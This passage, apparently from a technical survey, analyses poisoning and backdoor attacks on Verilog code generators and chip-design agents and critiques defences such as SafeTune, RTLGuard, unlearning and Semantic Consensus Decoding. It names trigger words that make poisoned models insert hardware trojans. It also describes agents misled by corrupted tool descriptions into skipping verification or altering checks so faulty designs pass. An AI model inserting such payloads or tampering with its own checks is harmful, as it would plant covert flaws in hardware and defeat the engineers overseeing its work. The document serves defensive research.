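| Corrupted item | Possible effect | Ordinary check that could stop it | When the check fails |
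|---|---|---|---|
| Example circuit | The model copies a fault into new RTL code | Simulation | The fault needs a rare condition |
| Tool description or skill | The agent skips a verification step | Engineers run the full set of checks themselves | The team relies on the agent's report |
| Manual or saved script | A tool ignores part of the design | Sign-off with separately stored scripts | Sign-off reuses the agent's script |
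| Design-rule file | The layout breaks a real factory rule | The factory checks the layout with its own file | The factory's file is corrupt too |

### The threats in the 2025 survey

The December 2025 survey by Zang and colleagues lists four threats to design by agents: hardware trojans in the model's suggestions, hallucinations (plausible but wrong output), leaks of private data, and "compromised artifacts", which include malicious rule files and commands injected into tool scripts. The survey recommends countering compromised artifacts by keeping generation auditable, reasoning about the rules and using deterministic checkers, which always give the same result for the same input.

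These are sensible concerns, but the works cited for them provide little evidence of attacks:

- Zang and colleagues write that TrojanStego shows how attackers can embed trojans in generated RTL code. In fact, *TrojanStego* (2025) is about language models that hide secrets in ordinary text. The abstract, reprinted in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), reports that such models transmitted 32-bit secrets with 87 per cent accuracy.
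- They cite TrojanWhisper for the risk that poisoned training data leads agents to insert backdoors. Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanWhisper*, actually test whether language models can find trojans in RTL code.
- They list DRC-Coder beside malicious rule files, but it is the checker-writing system described above and was not built to study attacks.
- They list SoCureLLM in the same place. Tarek, Saha and colleagues, in *SoCureLLM*, use language models to verify the security of large chip designs and write security policies.

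The last two may be cited as examples of defences, since the survey's table lists works on threats and defences in a single column. Either way, none of the four demonstrates an attack on a design agent through a rule file or script.

### Comparison with poisoned training

Retrieval poisoning needs less material than training poisoning. Yang and colleagues used about 600 poisoned examples in their main training experiment, while Gadey and colleagues used one library function per task, although the two figures measure different things. An attacker who plants a library entry also does not have to change the model's parameters, so checking or repairing the model does not protect against the attack.

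The entry works only when the search finds it, which limits the attacker. A backdoored model responds to its trigger word wherever the word appears, whereas CodePoisonRAG mostly affected the tasks it was built for. Some attacks aim more widely. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 31 of 64 attack studies as aiming at unknown future requests or at records not chosen in advance, but only 2 of 56 defence studies address such attacks.

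Retrieval poisoning is also easier to investigate and undo. As Ibnat and colleagues point out, a system like DeepV can show which modules it retrieved for each answer. A company that finds a bad module can delete it without retraining the model and, if it has kept logs, search them for every design that might have copied the module. Deleting the module does not repair code the generator has already written, and if engineers have added that code to the library, a copy of the bad module may remain there.

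DeepV's library, VerilogDB, is meant for training models as well as for retrieval, so one poisoned upload could reach a generator through its training data or through the files it retrieves.

### Reviewed libraries

The most direct defence is to control what enters the library. Agents should be able to read it but not change it, and somebody should review each addition. Digital signatures can show whether a file has changed since the review.

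Xu and colleagues count 42 studies whose main attack poisons stored knowledge, but only 4 whose main defence protects it in storage. Many other defences filter search results and rely on poisoned entries looking unusual, but a well-written module that fits its surroundings may not look unusual.

Reviewing every module in DeepV's public library would take about 3,400 hours at ten minutes per module. No request uses more than five modules, so a company could instead review each one the first time the system retrieves it.

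Language models could help with the review. In tests by Faruque and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found the trojans in all 14 infected designs. After the researchers renamed signals and restructured the code, GPT-4o found 12. But the tests included no clean designs, so they do not show how many of the 20,000 modules a model would wrongly flag.

### Limited permissions and independent checks

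A company can also restrict what an agent can do. The software that runs the agent should enforce the limits, as *SoK* recommends for skills that teams share, because a compromised skill cannot be relied on to enforce them. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) tests agents that work through a server with 14 fixed tools. Its purpose is reliability, but limiting an agent to a short list of operations also gives an attacker fewer options than letting it run any script it writes.

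Zang and colleagues recommend running scripts in an isolated environment and restoring an earlier version after a destructive mistake. These measures limit the damage from an obvious failure, but they help less with a subtle change to a timing setting, because nobody would know there was anything to undo.

The agent therefore needs to be unable to change the final checks. *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) suggests that agents interpret specifications and propose repairs, while conventional scripts and tools continue to run simulation and synthesis. For security, the agent should also have no write access to those scripts, the tests, the timing settings or the rule files. Engineers can then run the checks from a separate account, with a rule file obtained directly from the factory. An agent misled by a bad manual could still produce a faulty design, but it could not alter the checks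 to make that design pass.

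## Filtering training data and repairing poisoned code generators

A poisoned code generator is harder to clean than a reference library, because training spreads the effect of the bad examples across the model's parameters. A company can delete a bad module from a library, but with a code generator it has to remove the bad examples before training or try to repair the model afterwards.

Developers who train their own generator have the whole dataset and can filter it, but companies that download a finished generator usually have only the model, so they can only try to repair it.

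### How SafeTune filters a dataset

SafeTune, which Rezakhani and colleagues presented in April 2026, is meant for developers. It assumes that the developer has all the training pairs of requests and Verilog code, but has no golden references and cannot simulate the designs. The first three steps take place before training and the last one when the generator is in use:

1. A language model writes five versions of each request. A second model gives each version a risk score between 0 and 1, and SafeTune keeps the version with the lowest score.
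2. Software converts the code into a data-flow graph, and a GNN estimates the probability that it contains a trojan.
3. SafeTune drops every pair whose code scores above a threshold.
4. When an engineer makes a request, a language model rewords it before the generator receives it. If the request happened to contain a trigger word, the new version may not.

The researchers trained the model that scores the requests on scores from rules that flag trojan-related terms, suspicious numerical conditions and phrases that resemble triggers, so it learned to imitate those rules. It would probably give a low score to a harmless-looking word such as "robust", which was one of the triggers in the RTL-Breaker experiment.

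The GNN also needs 1,000 labelled examples for its own training. A developer without trusted data would have to get these from a public collection, which an attacker could also have poisoned.

### What each part achieved

To test SafeTune, Rezakhani and colleagues took 70 trojans from public collections and had ChatGPT-5.1 expand them into 2,500 examples. The trojans came from five types of circuit: a serial communication circuit (UART), a small microcontroller (PIC), two encryption circuits (AES and RSA) and a memory (SRAM). The clean examples came from a separate dataset, RTL++.

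They fine-tuned two generators on 1,000 examples and tested them with 125 requests, apparently 25 for each type of circuit. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

| Defence | UART | PIC | AES | RSA | SRAM | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Filtering alone | 100% | 76% | 88% | 92% | 96% | 91% |
| Rewording alone | 36% | 80% | 28% | 12% | 48% | 37% |
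| Both | 20% | 72% | 28% | 28% | 16% | 33% |

CodeLlama-13B gave similar results. Its overall rate was 96 per cent with no defence, 94 per cent with filtering, 40 per cent with rewording and 37 per cent with both.

The overall figure of 37 per cent for rewording alone looks wrong, because the five rates average 41 per cent. If 41 is correct, adding the filter helped somewhat more than the overall figures indicate. Most of that benefit came from the memory circuits, while the rate for RSA rose from 12 to 28 per cent. With about 25 requests per circuit, that rise is only four requests, so the results for single circuits are not very reliable.

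Even with both defences, the generator wrote a trojan for about one in three requests, so no chip company could safely use such a generator without checking the generated code by other means.

### Why filtering did so little

Rezakhani and colleagues do not report how many poisoned examples the filter caught. The GNN may have missed most of them, or the few it missed may have been enough to install the backdoor.

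GNNs can be poor at finding trojans written by language models. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the detector GNN4TJ on a large set of trojans that GPT-4.1 had added to Verilog designs. GNN4TJ found only 20 per cent of them and could not process 14 per cent of the designs. SafeTune's GNN should do better, since its training examples resembled the ones it had to filter. But like GNN4TJ, it has only two layers, which limits how far it can follow connections in the circuit.

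A fairly good filter could also fail. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 training examples contained trojans and the GNN caught 80 per cent of them. That would leave 80, about as many as Souly and colleagues needed to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a simple backdoor. Writing a trojan is a more complicated behaviour, but a filter may still have to catch nearly all the poisoned examples.

Rewording the training requests may even work against the developer. If the GNN misses a poisoned example, the rewording will have removed suspicious words from the request but left the trojan in the code. The generator then trains on an example that pairs an ordinary request with infected code.

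The filter may also have changed very little. The Qwen generator's pass@1 on VerilogEval was 37.1 per cent with and without filtering, and its pass@5 and pass@10 were also unchanged. Two generators trained on substantially different data would rarely match on all three scores.

### Why rewording worked better, and where it failed

Rewording every request does not require finding the poisoned examples, but it works only if it removes the trigger. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, rewording sometimes left a related word that could still activate the backdoor. Other triggers have to stay in the request. For example, an engineer who asks for an input called "writefifo", another RTL-Breaker trigger, may need that exact name to connect the module to the rest of the chip.

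Rewording might also remove necessary circuit details, such as the width of a signal. Rezakhani and colleagues compare the benchmark scores of generators trained with and without filtering, but give no separate score for reworded requests, so it is unknown how much rewording lowers the scores, if at all.

The defences were least effective for the PIC microcontrollers. With the Qwen generator, rewording alone had no effect, and both defences together only reduced the ASR from 80 to 72 per cent. With CodeLlama-13B, the final ASR was 64 per cent, again the highest of the five circuits. Rezakhani and colleagues suggest that broad patterns of meaning, rather than exact words, activate some payloads.

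The type of circuit itself may have become the trigger. All the trojans were in five types of circuit, and the clean examples came from a different dataset. If that dataset contained few microcontrollers, nearly every microcontroller in the training data was infected. Rewording an engineer's request can remove a suspicious word, but the request must still specify a microcontroller. This would not explain why rewording worked so well for AES and RSA, unless the clean data included more encryption circuits.

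The researchers could have settled the question by using plain language to ask both the poisoned generator and an unpoisoned one for microcontrollers, but they report neither test. They also do not explain how they decided whether generated code contained a trojan.

### Repairing a finished model with a trusted teacher

In August 2026 the same group published RTLGuard, a method for companies that obtain a finished generator from somebody else. Rezakhani and colleagues assume that the company has a limited set of trusted pairs of requests and code. It does not know the trigger and has none of the original training data. The repair has four steps:

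1. The company takes a general code model that it trusts, usually a smaller one, and fine-tunes it on the trusted pairs. This model is the teacher, and it does not change any further.
2. The company attaches an adapter to the suspect model, which is called the student. The adapter is a small set of new parameters, and the student's original parameters stay fixed.
3. Both models process the trusted pairs. Training adjusts the adapter so that the student gets better at predicting the trusted code and becomes more like the teacher.
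4. The company discards the teacher and uses the repaired student.

Training tries to make the following total, called the loss, as small as possible:

total loss = 1.0 × cross-entropy + 0.9 × distillation + 0.03 × feature alignment

Cross-entropy measures how well the student predicts the trusted code, one token at a time. The penalty is about 0.1 if the student gives the correct next token a probability of 90 per cent, and about 0.7 if it gives it 50 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same term.

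Distillation compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token. The trusted code contains only one correct token at each point, but the teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives are reasonable. RTLGuard flattens both sets of probabilities before comparing them so the less likely tokens have more influence.

Feature alignment compares the internal states of the student and teacher models. Just before a model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers. The feature alignment term is the squared distance between the student's list and the teacher's, averaged over the tokens of the code. The two lists can have different lengths, so RTLGuard also learns a conversion from one to the other.

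The weights do not show how important each term is, because the terms are on different scales. A squared distance between two lists of thousands of numbers can be large, so even a weight of 0.03 may have a strong effect. Rezakhani and colleagues tested leaving terms out, but report no tests with other weights.

### How well the repair worked

The researchers tried the repair on the four heavily poisoned generators described earlier, using 5,000 trusted pairs to prepare the teachers. The table shows the results on 100 test requests with different teachers, all versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

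| Student | Teacher size | ASR, poisoned | ASR, repaired | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, poisoned | Pass@1, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7B | 91% | 16% | 32% | 19% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.5B | 91% | 32% | 32% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3B | 94% | 18% | 42% | 18% | 44% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3B | 93% | 18% | 36% | 21% | 40% |
| CodeV-R1 | 3B | 68% | 16% | 57% | 29% | 31% |
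| CodeV-R1 | 1.5B | 68% | 20% | 57% | 29% | 21% |

In the best-known case, the ASR of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 91 to 16 per cent and its pass@1 rose from 19.23 to 45.51 per cent. Its pass@1 before poisoning was only 32.05 per cent, so besides undoing the damage, the trusted pairs used in the repair also taught the model to write better Verilog.

A company may have no reason to repair the model, since it could use the teacher instead. The teacher in this case is the same size as the student and from the same family, and the company has already trained it on trusted Verilog. Rezakhani and colleagues do not report the teacher's pass@1, so readers cannot tell whether the repaired student is better than the teacher.

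Repair makes more sense when the suspect model has a skill that the company cannot easily reproduce. The closest example is CodeV-R1, a model specialised in Verilog. Repair removed most of its trojans but left its pass@1 at 31 per cent, far below the original 57. With the smallest teacher, pass@1 fell below even the poisoned model's score.

The poisoning also lowered performance enough for a buyer to notice. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved only 30 of the benchmark's 156 tasks afterwards, compared with 50 for the public original. An attacker who wanted to sell the model would try to avoid such a drop, probably by using far fewer poisoned examples. The experiment does not show how well RTLGuard repairs a model with a subtler backdoor.

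### What the teacher adds

Fine-tuning on the trusted pairs without a teacher reduced the ASR of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 91 to 30 per cent, which was most of the total reduction. Adding the teacher lowered it further to 16 per cent and accounted for a large part of the rise in pass@1.

| Repair of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | ASR | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 19% |
| Clean fine-tuning alone | 30% | 31% |
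| Clean fine-tuning and distillation | 19% | 40% |
| RTLGuard, all three terms | 16% | 46% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 24% | 44% |
| Selective Amnesia | 22% | 29% |

The last two methods come from research on image recognition. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on a small set of clean pictures, then uses this copy as a teacher, training the original network to respond to the same areas of each picture. With 5 per cent of the clean training data, this reduced the average attack success rate of six attacks from 99 to 7 per cent, while fine-tuning alone reduced it to 37 per cent.

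*Selective Amnesia* (2022) presents a method that makes a network forget what it has learned, including the backdoor, and then restores its normal performance with clean examples. On three standard image datasets, it needed clean data equal to 0.1 per cent of the training set for forgetting and 10 per cent for recovery. Recovery seems harder for Verilog, since the generator's pass@1 reached only 29 per cent.

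RTLGuard had the best result on both measures, but it led Neural Attention Distillation by only 8 of the 100 test requests and 2 of the 156 benchmark tasks. Differences that small could be due to chance. Rezakhani and colleagues also do not describe how they adapted the two older methods to Verilog, and a better adaptation might have closed the gap.

### Whether the test included a real backdoor

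A second test of RTLGuard adds to the suspicion that the poisoned models had learned to put trojans into almost anything, whether or not the request contained a trigger. The researchers used 100 requests chosen at random from another dataset, do not mention adding a trigger, and again report an ASR of 91 per cent for the poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. However, each of the four poisoned models has exactly the same ASR in both tests, so the researchers may have reused the figures from the first. A general habit of writing trojans would be easier to correct than a backdoor, because the trusted pairs contain ordinary requests followed by clean code, which directly contradicts the habit. The pairs would not contradict a backdoor triggered by a particular word if that word never appeared in the trusted requests.

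In *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had already combined the same three loss terms with a small trusted teacher to repair language models that classify short texts. In one test, the characters "mn" activated the backdoor in a Llama 3 model. Fine-tuning the model on clean data with an adapter left the ASR at 99.78 per cent, while the teacher-guided method reduced it to 2.20 per cent. They argue that an adapter changes too few parameters to make a model forget its trigger without further guidance.

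This result suggests that a teacher can help even when the clean examples do not contain the trigger, which is encouraging for RTLGuard. It also gives reason to distrust the 30 per cent that clean fine-tuning achieved in the Verilog experiment. Clean fine-tuning alone might do little against a backdoor tied to a specific word. However, classifying a short text is much simpler than writing a circuit. To find out whether Zhao and colleagues' result carries over, researchers would need to test RTLGuard on generators with a known trigger word, such as those that Yang and colleagues built.

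### A language model as the judge

The ASR figures for RTLGuard come from another language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It was given each request with the generated code and labelled the code as clean or as containing a trojan. The ASR is the share of the 100 outputs labelled as containing a trojan.

Interpreting that share requires knowing how often the judge raises a false alarm. The simplest test would be to give the same 100 requests to an unpoisoned generator, but Rezakhani and colleagues do not report one. An ASR of 16 per cent after repair would mean that few real trojans remained if the judge also flagged 10 per cent of the unpoisoned generator's code, but that 16 remained if it flagged none.

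False alarms are a particular concern because small generators make many mistakes. The repaired Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fails more than half of the VerilogEval tasks. Most of the trojans the judge reported after repair were the kind that changes a circuit's function, which ordinary bugs also do.

The large reduction is probably real, although the exact number of remaining trojans is uncertain. The judge's mistakes cannot explain the whole reduction. When the researchers used a different adapter, DoRA, the judge flagged only 9 of the 100 outputs. Even if all nine were false alarms, the false-alarm rate on such code would be about 9 per cent, far below the 91 per cent for the poisoned model. Bugs alone do not explain the reduction either. With the smallest teacher, CodeV-R1 wrote less correct code after the repair, yet its ASR still dropped from 68 to 20 per cent.

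The researchers checked the judge's results for one of the repaired models in two ways. A second judge from a different model family, DeepSeek-Coder, gave the same ASR of 12 per cent on the second set of requests. This is reassuring, although the two judges could have flagged different outputs. People also inspected all the outputs labelled as trojans and a random selection of the others, and agreed with the judge more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers do not report how many outputs these people inspected or whether they knew the judge's answers beforehand.

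The second judge was a useful precaution, because the main judge, all the teachers and two of the four students are Qwen models. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that using one model family to both generate and judge code can make an evaluation circular, and that superficially plausible code can mislead a judge.

### How reliable such judges are elsewhere

Studies of other language models give a rough idea of the error rates. In the TrojanLoC experiment, Xiao and colleagues removed comments and names that gave the answer away, then asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini whether Verilog modules contained trojans. GPT-4o missed 6 per cent of the infected modules and GPT-4o-mini missed 15 per cent. The published scores imply that they wrongly flagged about 4 and 7 per cent of the clean modules, respectively. Those clean modules were working designs from public code and textbooks, and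 buggy code from a weak generator would probably cause more false alarms.

In the TrojanWhisper study, Faruque and colleagues found that results also depend on which model checks the code. Llama 3.1 found all 14 trojans in the original designs but also raised four false alarms. After the researchers changed the code's names and structure, it missed two trojans and raised six false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Pro missed no trojans and raised no false alarms in either test.

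The models in that study were much worse at identifying the type of trojan. GPT-4o classified 10 of the 14 correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro only 8. RTLGuard relies on a language model to sort trojans by type, so these results weaken one of its secondary findings, that trojans which change a circuit's function are the hardest to remove.

Results from ordinary software vary widely. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, a language-model judge correctly cleared 77.1 per cent of safe code and raised false alarms on the rest. An ASR of 16 per cent measured by such a judge would be meaningless, since false alarms alone could account for it. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that information around the code, such as the author's identity or an earlier verdict, can bias a model's decision.

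Judges perform better when they are given a description of the flaw to look for. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge had to decide whether a reported flaw matched the evidence of a known vulnerability. Two security researchers labelled 50 of the reports without seeing the judge's answers, which matched their labels on 48. Verilog researchers could use the same approach by planting known payloads and giving the judge a description of each one. The ASR would then measure how often the generator wrote a particular trojan, rather than how often its code looked suspicious.

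### Making a model forget known examples

A developer may learn only after training that some examples were malicious, for instance when a contributor turns out to be an impostor. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of those examples without retraining the model from scratch. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods on Verilog generators in *SALAD*.

The methods need the examples the model should forget, and the researchers also supplied a set whose effect it should keep. In simplified form, training minimises this quantity:

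loss on the examples to keep − λ × loss on the examples to forget

The minus sign rewards the model for getting worse at predicting the unwanted examples, and λ sets the strength of that reward. If λ is too high, the model may also lose its general ability to write Verilog.

For the test with malicious code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on RTLCoder's dataset plus 835 designs with a payload from RTL-Breaker, then measured how much of the text of those 835 designs the model reproduced. The overlap was 94.33 per cent for the poisoned model and 72.48 per cent after SimNPO, a fairly gentle unlearning method. A model that had never seen the malicious designs scored 74.33 per cent, so by this measure unlearning brought the model back to about normal.

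The harshest method, gradient ascent, cut the overlap to 2.8 per cent after one pass through the data. This is not a better result, because even a clean model should reproduce much of the ordinary code in these designs. In a related test of unlearning leaked benchmark answers, gradient ascent reduced pass@1 on VerilogEval to zero after three passes. SimNPO left it at 32 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for a clean model.

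Text overlap is a poor measure of whether a backdoor has been removed. The clean model's high score shows that most of the text in the malicious designs is ordinary Verilog. A payload may be only two lines long, so a model could keep it and still have a normal overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the model's memorisation of the designs also fell, but they do not report how often it still wrote the payload when it was given the trigger. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* describes a similar difficulty for language models in general and proposes disturbing a model's internal activity to test what it still retains.

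Most buyers of finished models cannot use unlearning because they do not have the malicious examples it requires. It suits a developer that has kept its training data and can identify the bad part. Such a developer could also fine-tune the original model again without the 835 designs. That may well be affordable for a dataset of RTLCoder's size, and it is certain to remove the poison if the developer has found all of it. Unlearning has a clearer advantage when the bad examples entered during pretraining, which is far more expensive to repeat.

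## Suppressing a trigger while code is being written

A company that can neither filter the training data nor repair a suspect generator can still change how the generator chooses each token. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed a way to do this called Semantic Consensus Decoding (SCD), which runs the generator on both the engineer's original request and a version cut down to what the circuit must do. Where the two requests lead to very different code, SCD follows the shorter request. The user does not need to know the trigger, see the training data or change the model's parameters.

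### The evidence for the hypothesis

SCD relies on the hypothesis, introduced earlier, that attackers hide triggers in non-functional wording. Yang and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for it.

Published attacks on text and code models mostly use rare tokens, stylistic sentences, quality adjectives or comments as triggers, apart from the exceptions in RTL-Breaker mentioned earlier.

The other is that poisoned generators keep their pass@1 even when every request contains the trigger. The generated code passes the tests because the payload adds a signal that affects no output. It would still pass if an attacker tied the same payload to a functional phrase such as "8-bit", contrary to Yang and colleagues' reasoning that a trigger in the functional wording would have made some tests fail.

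### Extracting the functional requirements

A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters writes the reduced request. Given a request for a "security 8-bit synchronous counter" with clean code, it should return only "8-bit synchronous counter".

To train it, two Verilog engineers marked up 100 requests from RTLCoder's dataset by hand. GPT-4o processed thousands more using these as examples, and GPT-5 discarded the poor results, which left 9,600 training examples. Training took about 20 minutes.

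Two engineers then rated the extractor on 100 benchmark requests. It kept every functional requirement and removed everything else in 80 cases, made minor errors in 17 and lost important information in 3. Some of the failures involved phrases such as "efficient implementation", which can be a vague wish or a real constraint on the circuit.

"Secure" is ambiguous in the same way. An engineer who asks for a secure memory may want it to erase its contents after use, but the extractor is trained to delete security adjectives. A benchmark would not reveal the loss unless its tests checked for erasure.

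### Blending two sets of scores

Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The higher the score, the more likely the model is to choose that token. SCD computes the scores twice, once with the full request and once with the reduced one, and blends them:

blended score = reduced score + w × (full score − reduced score)

w = exp(−β × D)

D = √(average of (full score − reduced score)² over the vocabulary)

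D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and β sets how strongly SCD reacts to it. The default is β = 1.5. Suppose a token scores 4 with the full request and 1 with the reduced one:

- If D is 0.1, w is 0.86 and the blended score is 3.58, close to the original.
- If D is 2, w is 0.05 and the blended score is 1.15, close to the score for the reduced request.

In an ordinary request, the deleted words should affect little more than style, so D should be small. If the request contains a trigger, only the full request activates the backdoor, so D should rise when the generator is about to write the payload.

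*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) describes contrastive decoding, a related family of methods that also compare two sets of scores. These methods penalise tokens that score highly under the reference model or prompt, whereas SCD moves the scores towards its reference, the reduced request.

### Three ways to clean a request

Yang and colleagues compared SCD with three defences that alter the request before the generator receives it.

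*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) removes words that do not fit their sentence. It uses the language model GPT-2 to measure how deleting each word changes the sentence's predictability. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting "cf" makes the sentence much more predictable, so ONION removes it. In tests on text classifiers, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points on average, though by less when the trigger was a whole sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues tuned a threshold to spare ordinary words, whereas Yang and colleagues always removed a fixed number of tokens, either one or five.

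Back-translation means translating the request into another language and back. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to translate into Chinese and back. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2021) had earlier tested back-translation through German on a backdoored translation system. The system's output was scored from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched the attacker's intended sentence. On one dataset, back-translation reduced the score to 1.8 when the triggers were nonsense words, but only to 25 when they were synonyms of ordinary words.

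Yang and colleagues paraphrased each request by telling GPT-5 to assume it was unsafe and reword it. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) had tested paraphrasing against prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

### Attack success rates

The experiments used the poisoned generators, benchmarks and triggers described earlier ("cf", the sentence about correct code, and "security"), and every request contained a trigger. The table gives the ASR averaged over the three models and three triggers. The pass@1 column leaves out CodeLlama-7B, whose scores under SCD are unreliable.

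| Defence | ASR, VerilogEval | ASR, ResBench | Pass@1, VerilogEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 93% | 44% |
| ONION, one token removed | 81% | 56% | 41% |
| ONION, five tokens removed | 60% | 12% | 38% |
| Back-translation | 69% | 48% | 45% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 13% | 42% |
| SCD | 2.16% | 1.39% | 44% |

The ResBench figure for SCD is slightly too low. The CodeLlama-7B results behind it match those Yang and colleagues list elsewhere for β = 2.5, not for the default of 1.5. With the default throughout, the average is about 2.6 per cent, still far below those of the other defences.

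Most of SCD's advantage over paraphrasing comes from the trigger word "security". On VerilogEval, this trigger succeeded in at most 2.4 per cent of cases under SCD, but in 46 to 51 per cent after paraphrasing, because a reworded request could still contain a related word. SafeTune's rewording of requests also left more than a third of attacks working.

SCD had a smaller advantage over paraphrasing against the cruder triggers, and paraphrasing sometimes did better. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on ResBench, the sentence trigger succeeded in 5 per cent of cases under SCD and in none after paraphrasing.

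ONION did much better on ResBench than on VerilogEval because ResBench's requests are shorter, so deleting five tokens is more likely to remove the trigger. The deletions also remove details of the circuit, which is why pass@1 is lower.

SCD kept the ASR low when Yang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate and model size in attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder. The ASR rose from 1.5 to 4.7 per cent as the poisoning rate went from 1 to 10 per cent, and it stayed between 3.2 and 4.3 per cent for models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

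### The effect on code quality

Yang and colleagues report that SCD raised CodeLlama-7B's pass@1 on VerilogEval to an average of 44.16 per cent across three triggers, 8.9 percentage points above the clean model. This gain is doubtful because some tasks seem to have been left out. One of the three scores is 43.18 per cent, which would be 67.4 of VerilogEval's 156 tasks, not a whole number. The published percentages instead fit 132 tasks for the "cf" trigger and 84 for each of the other two. If the missing tasks were harder than average, leaving them out would raise pass@1 even if the code was no better.

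The results for the other two models are more informative. SCD raised DeepSeek-Coder-7B's pass@1 by 0.6 points and lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's by 1.3, compared with the same poisoned models without a defence. Both changes are too small to mean much on 156 tasks, so SCD seems to do little harm on this benchmark.

All these scores come from requests that contain a trigger. Yang and colleagues do not report pass@1 under SCD for requests without one, which would be nearly all of an engineer's requests. They also caution that real specifications can be longer and messier than benchmark tasks.

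### The claimed limit on an attacker's influence

Yang and colleagues also present a mathematical limit on what any attacker can achieve against SCD. Suppose the trigger raises the score of a malicious token by some amount, the shift. After blending, the shift is multiplied by w. They assume that D is about as large as the shift, which gives:

remaining shift = shift × exp(−β × shift)

Under this assumption, a stronger backdoor is also suppressed more strongly. The remaining shift reaches its maximum of 1/(βe), where e is about 2.718, when the original shift is 1/β. With β = 1.5, the maximum is about 0.25, which multiplies the odds of choosing the token by less than 1.3, so even the strongest backdoor would have little influence.

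The algebra is correct, but the assumption is weak. D is an average over the whole vocabulary, while an attacker only needs to raise the score of the next token in the malicious code. Take a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, roughly the size of Qwen2.5-Coder's, and suppose that the trigger raises one score by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. Using the same formulas:

D = √(10² ÷ 150,000) ≈ 0.026

w = exp(−1.5 × 0.026) ≈ 0.96

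The remaining shift is about 9.6, nearly 40 times the published limit, and it multiplies the token's odds by about 15,000. If a trigger changes only one score, the true limit is the published one multiplied by the square root of the vocabulary size. Here that is about 95, which is far too high to offer any protection.

D equals the shift only if every score moves by that amount. If all the scores moved by that amount in the same direction, the generator's choices would not change, because those choices depend only on the differences between scores. SCD could therefore react strongly to a shift that has no effect on the code.

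The measured results are much better than the single-token calculation would suggest. This table shows the average ASR on VerilogEval for different values of β:

| Model | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 89% | 88% | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92% | 80% | 20% | 3% | 1% |

If D had been only 0.026 when the generators began writing the payload, w would have stayed above 0.9 at every β in the table, and most attacks would probably still have succeeded. D must therefore have been much larger, which is plausible because deleting words from a request changes the scores of many tokens at once. Yang and colleagues publish no measurements of D, so readers cannot check how close it came to the shift.

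The experiments are good evidence that SCD works against these three triggers, but the bound does not guarantee that it will work against others. Someone who controls the training could limit the backdoor's effect to the scores of a few tokens by penalising changes to all the others. This would be much harder for an attacker who only contributes data, which is the kind Yang and colleagues assume. However, they recommend SCD to people who use third-party models, whose suppliers do control the training.

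The table also shows that different models need different values of β. A β of 0.5 stopped every attack on DeepSeek-Coder-7B and almost none on CodeLlama-7B. Yang and colleagues chose 1.5 after seeing these results. A user facing an unknown backdoor could not run the same comparison, but could choose a higher value to be safe. At β = 2.5, no trigger succeeded in more than 3.6 per cent of cases on either benchmark, and pass@1 changed little.

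### Triggers that survive the extraction

SCD offers no protection if the extractor keeps the trigger. Both versions of the request then activate the backdoor, so the two sets of scores agree and the generator writes the malicious code. Yang and colleagues suggest that a request for a debug output port, or for special handling of a particular input value, might survive extraction.

They promise an evaluation against attackers who know about the extractor, but they do not run such an attack. Instead, they test a more drastic defence that reduces the request to only the module header, which gives the module's name and its list of inputs and outputs. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and β = 1.5, the ASR fell from 92 per cent to 0, but pass@1 also fell, from 46 to 17 per cent. A header contains too little information about the circuit, since an adder and a multiplier can have the same one.

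This experiment also shows that SCD's blending cannot distinguish a malicious difference between the two versions from a useful one. When the reduced version lacked necessary information, SCD suppressed that information along with the trigger. The same could happen on a smaller scale whenever the extractor mistakenly deletes a real requirement.

The header itself can contain a trigger. Two of the triggers that Mankali and colleagues used in RTL-Breaker were a module name and an input name, both of which belong in the header. Yang and colleagues assume that the header contains no trigger, and the generator receives it with both versions of the request.

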